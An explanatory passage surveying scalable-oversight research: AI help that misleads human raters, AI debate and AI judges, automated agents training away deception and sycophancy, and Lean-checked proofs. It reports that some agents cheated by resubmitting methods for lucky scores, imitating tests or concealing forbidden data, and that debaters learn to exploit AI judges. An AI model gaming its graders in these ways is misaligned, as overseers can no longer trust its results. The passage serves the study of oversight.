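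In one form of help, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A rise of 7.3 percentage points on the items that Sonnet got right nearly offset this fall.

This makes people much less useful as a check on the model. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people with help were right on 20.6% of those, or about 7.1% of all items. The best possible score from choosing between their answers and Sonnet's therefore falls from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A developer who looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would hardly notice this drop.

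In the other form of help, Gemini divided each item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers rather than supplying their own.

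In one example, raters chose between two replies to someone asking whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The replies were nearly identical, but one ended by asking about a film the person had watched. Three raters without help preferred that reply, as had the person in the original conversation. Both models flagged the mention of a film as unprompted, and all six raters who had help chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the models were given the earlier conversation, where the film had presumably come up.

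These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the help. The three conditions were separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each form of help also used a different model. The same pattern appeared with both forms of help, so the help is a likely explanation, but not the only possible one.

The effect also varied by task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On a set of factual questions, the three suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assisting model couldn't search the web.

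Choosing between the human's answer and the model's was just as difficult. The researchers tried rules such as believing whichever side was more confident, in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, scored on average 0.3 points lower than always trusting the better of the two. On 39 unsafe household tasks, people were right, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on confidence kept Sonnet's answer.

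The researchers suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, which had worked better in an earlier fact-checking study, or asking people for their judgement before they see any advice. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had found a similar approach on their own, asking the model for individual facts before asking about the question as a whole. One explained that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers".

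### Debates about disputed facts

Debate has had its best recent results with people who held strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones". In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and cited sources, while in others a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Participants could ask questions in both kinds of session.

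Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People with mainstream views ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with one adviser. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate, but they ended up only 4.7 points more accurate than with one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

A single adviser could persuade people whether or not it was right, though it did so more often when it was right. When it argued against a wrong answer, people switched to the right one 75% of the time, but they also gave up a right answer 51% of the time when it argued against that.

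Debate again had an advantage in the comparison, because the adviser was wrong in half the sessions. But the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on that comparison. It shows that people can learn something from hearing both sides, even when they have already made up their minds about the subject.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer trial with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and made sure about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Each person judged only one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it was about 50% after advice from a single adviser.

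The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and with so few, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The debate group also happened to start about ten points lower than the group with a single adviser, so part of its rise may be a return to the average.

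Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. More confident people were right more often, unlike in many of the experiments on calibration. Of the people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. But people were that confident in only 28% of their verdicts.

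The evidence on AI critiques is also mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT helped individual reviewers find bugs, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### AI judges

A developer who can't make human judges more reliable might replace them with AI judges, which are cheap, don't tire, and are sometimes more accurate. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for AI judges without those backgrounds and beliefs.

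But the debates that helped people in Carro and colleagues' trial did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Adding more AI judges didn't help either. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to hold a false belief, and the larger panels were no more accurate. When the copies discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give in, and in panels of three they did so more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, those in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion improved the accuracy of the seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. This is what one would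 expect if copies of a model share the same weaknesses.

Models can learn to exploit an AI judge they are trained against, just as they can with human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine-generated labels can be "brittle or exploitable". Carro and colleagues mention a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved models' mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also mention the first evidence that debate training leads to less such exploitation than ordinary training with AI feedback.

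*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which models, instead of competing in a debate, work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This removes the incentive to win by persuasion, but as in debate, the judge still has to get the simpler points right.

### Training against fixed measures

People can also choose tests in advance instead of judging individual answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests of the fault.

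The score for a single test is

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the tests using the geometric mean, multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average gives it 33%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore can't make up for failing one test by doing very well on another.

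The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, but each researcher had only one attempt and could not revise it, while the top AI method was the best of roughly 150.

In this process, people must judge which tests capture what deception is, rather than whether each answer is deceptive. When the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or concealed their use of forbidden data.

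Chen and colleagues chose these faults because researchers already know how to measure them. They contrast this work with the hard-to-supervise tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, for which nobody has a test that could replace human judgement.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has come closest to doing without human checkers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians write the theorem and proof as code for software such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows.

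On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had produced the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No human referee could have reviewed the proof in a reasonable time.

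Even so, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things they confirmed.

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
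3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some written by other people in other programming languages, in case Lean itself had a fault.

Computers did nearly all of the work in the last three. The first still depended on people, because no program can tell whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but uses a definition of "prime" that accidentally includes every odd number. The proof then takes one line, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1) and both of those are odd. Lean would rightly accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

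A simpler mismatch appeared in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that readers need to test AI-generated code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the post's count that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

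A reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked its main theorem, but for about one theorem in eight that would have been wrong. This was not deception, because OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and many experts have read them. The statements of newer theorems may rely on long chains of definitions that few people have examined. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal code, but they fear that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

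AI can also help people check mathematics that isn't in formal code. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. This is the kind of help Bowman and colleagues hoped for, because a reader who knows where a suspected error is can check that step without working through all 940 pages.

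Formal proof works well in mathematics because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to know. Engineers can do the same for some software, such as a program that must sort a list. But nobody has written a formal statement that means "this model will not deceive its users", and if someone did, people would still have to judge whether it was the right one.
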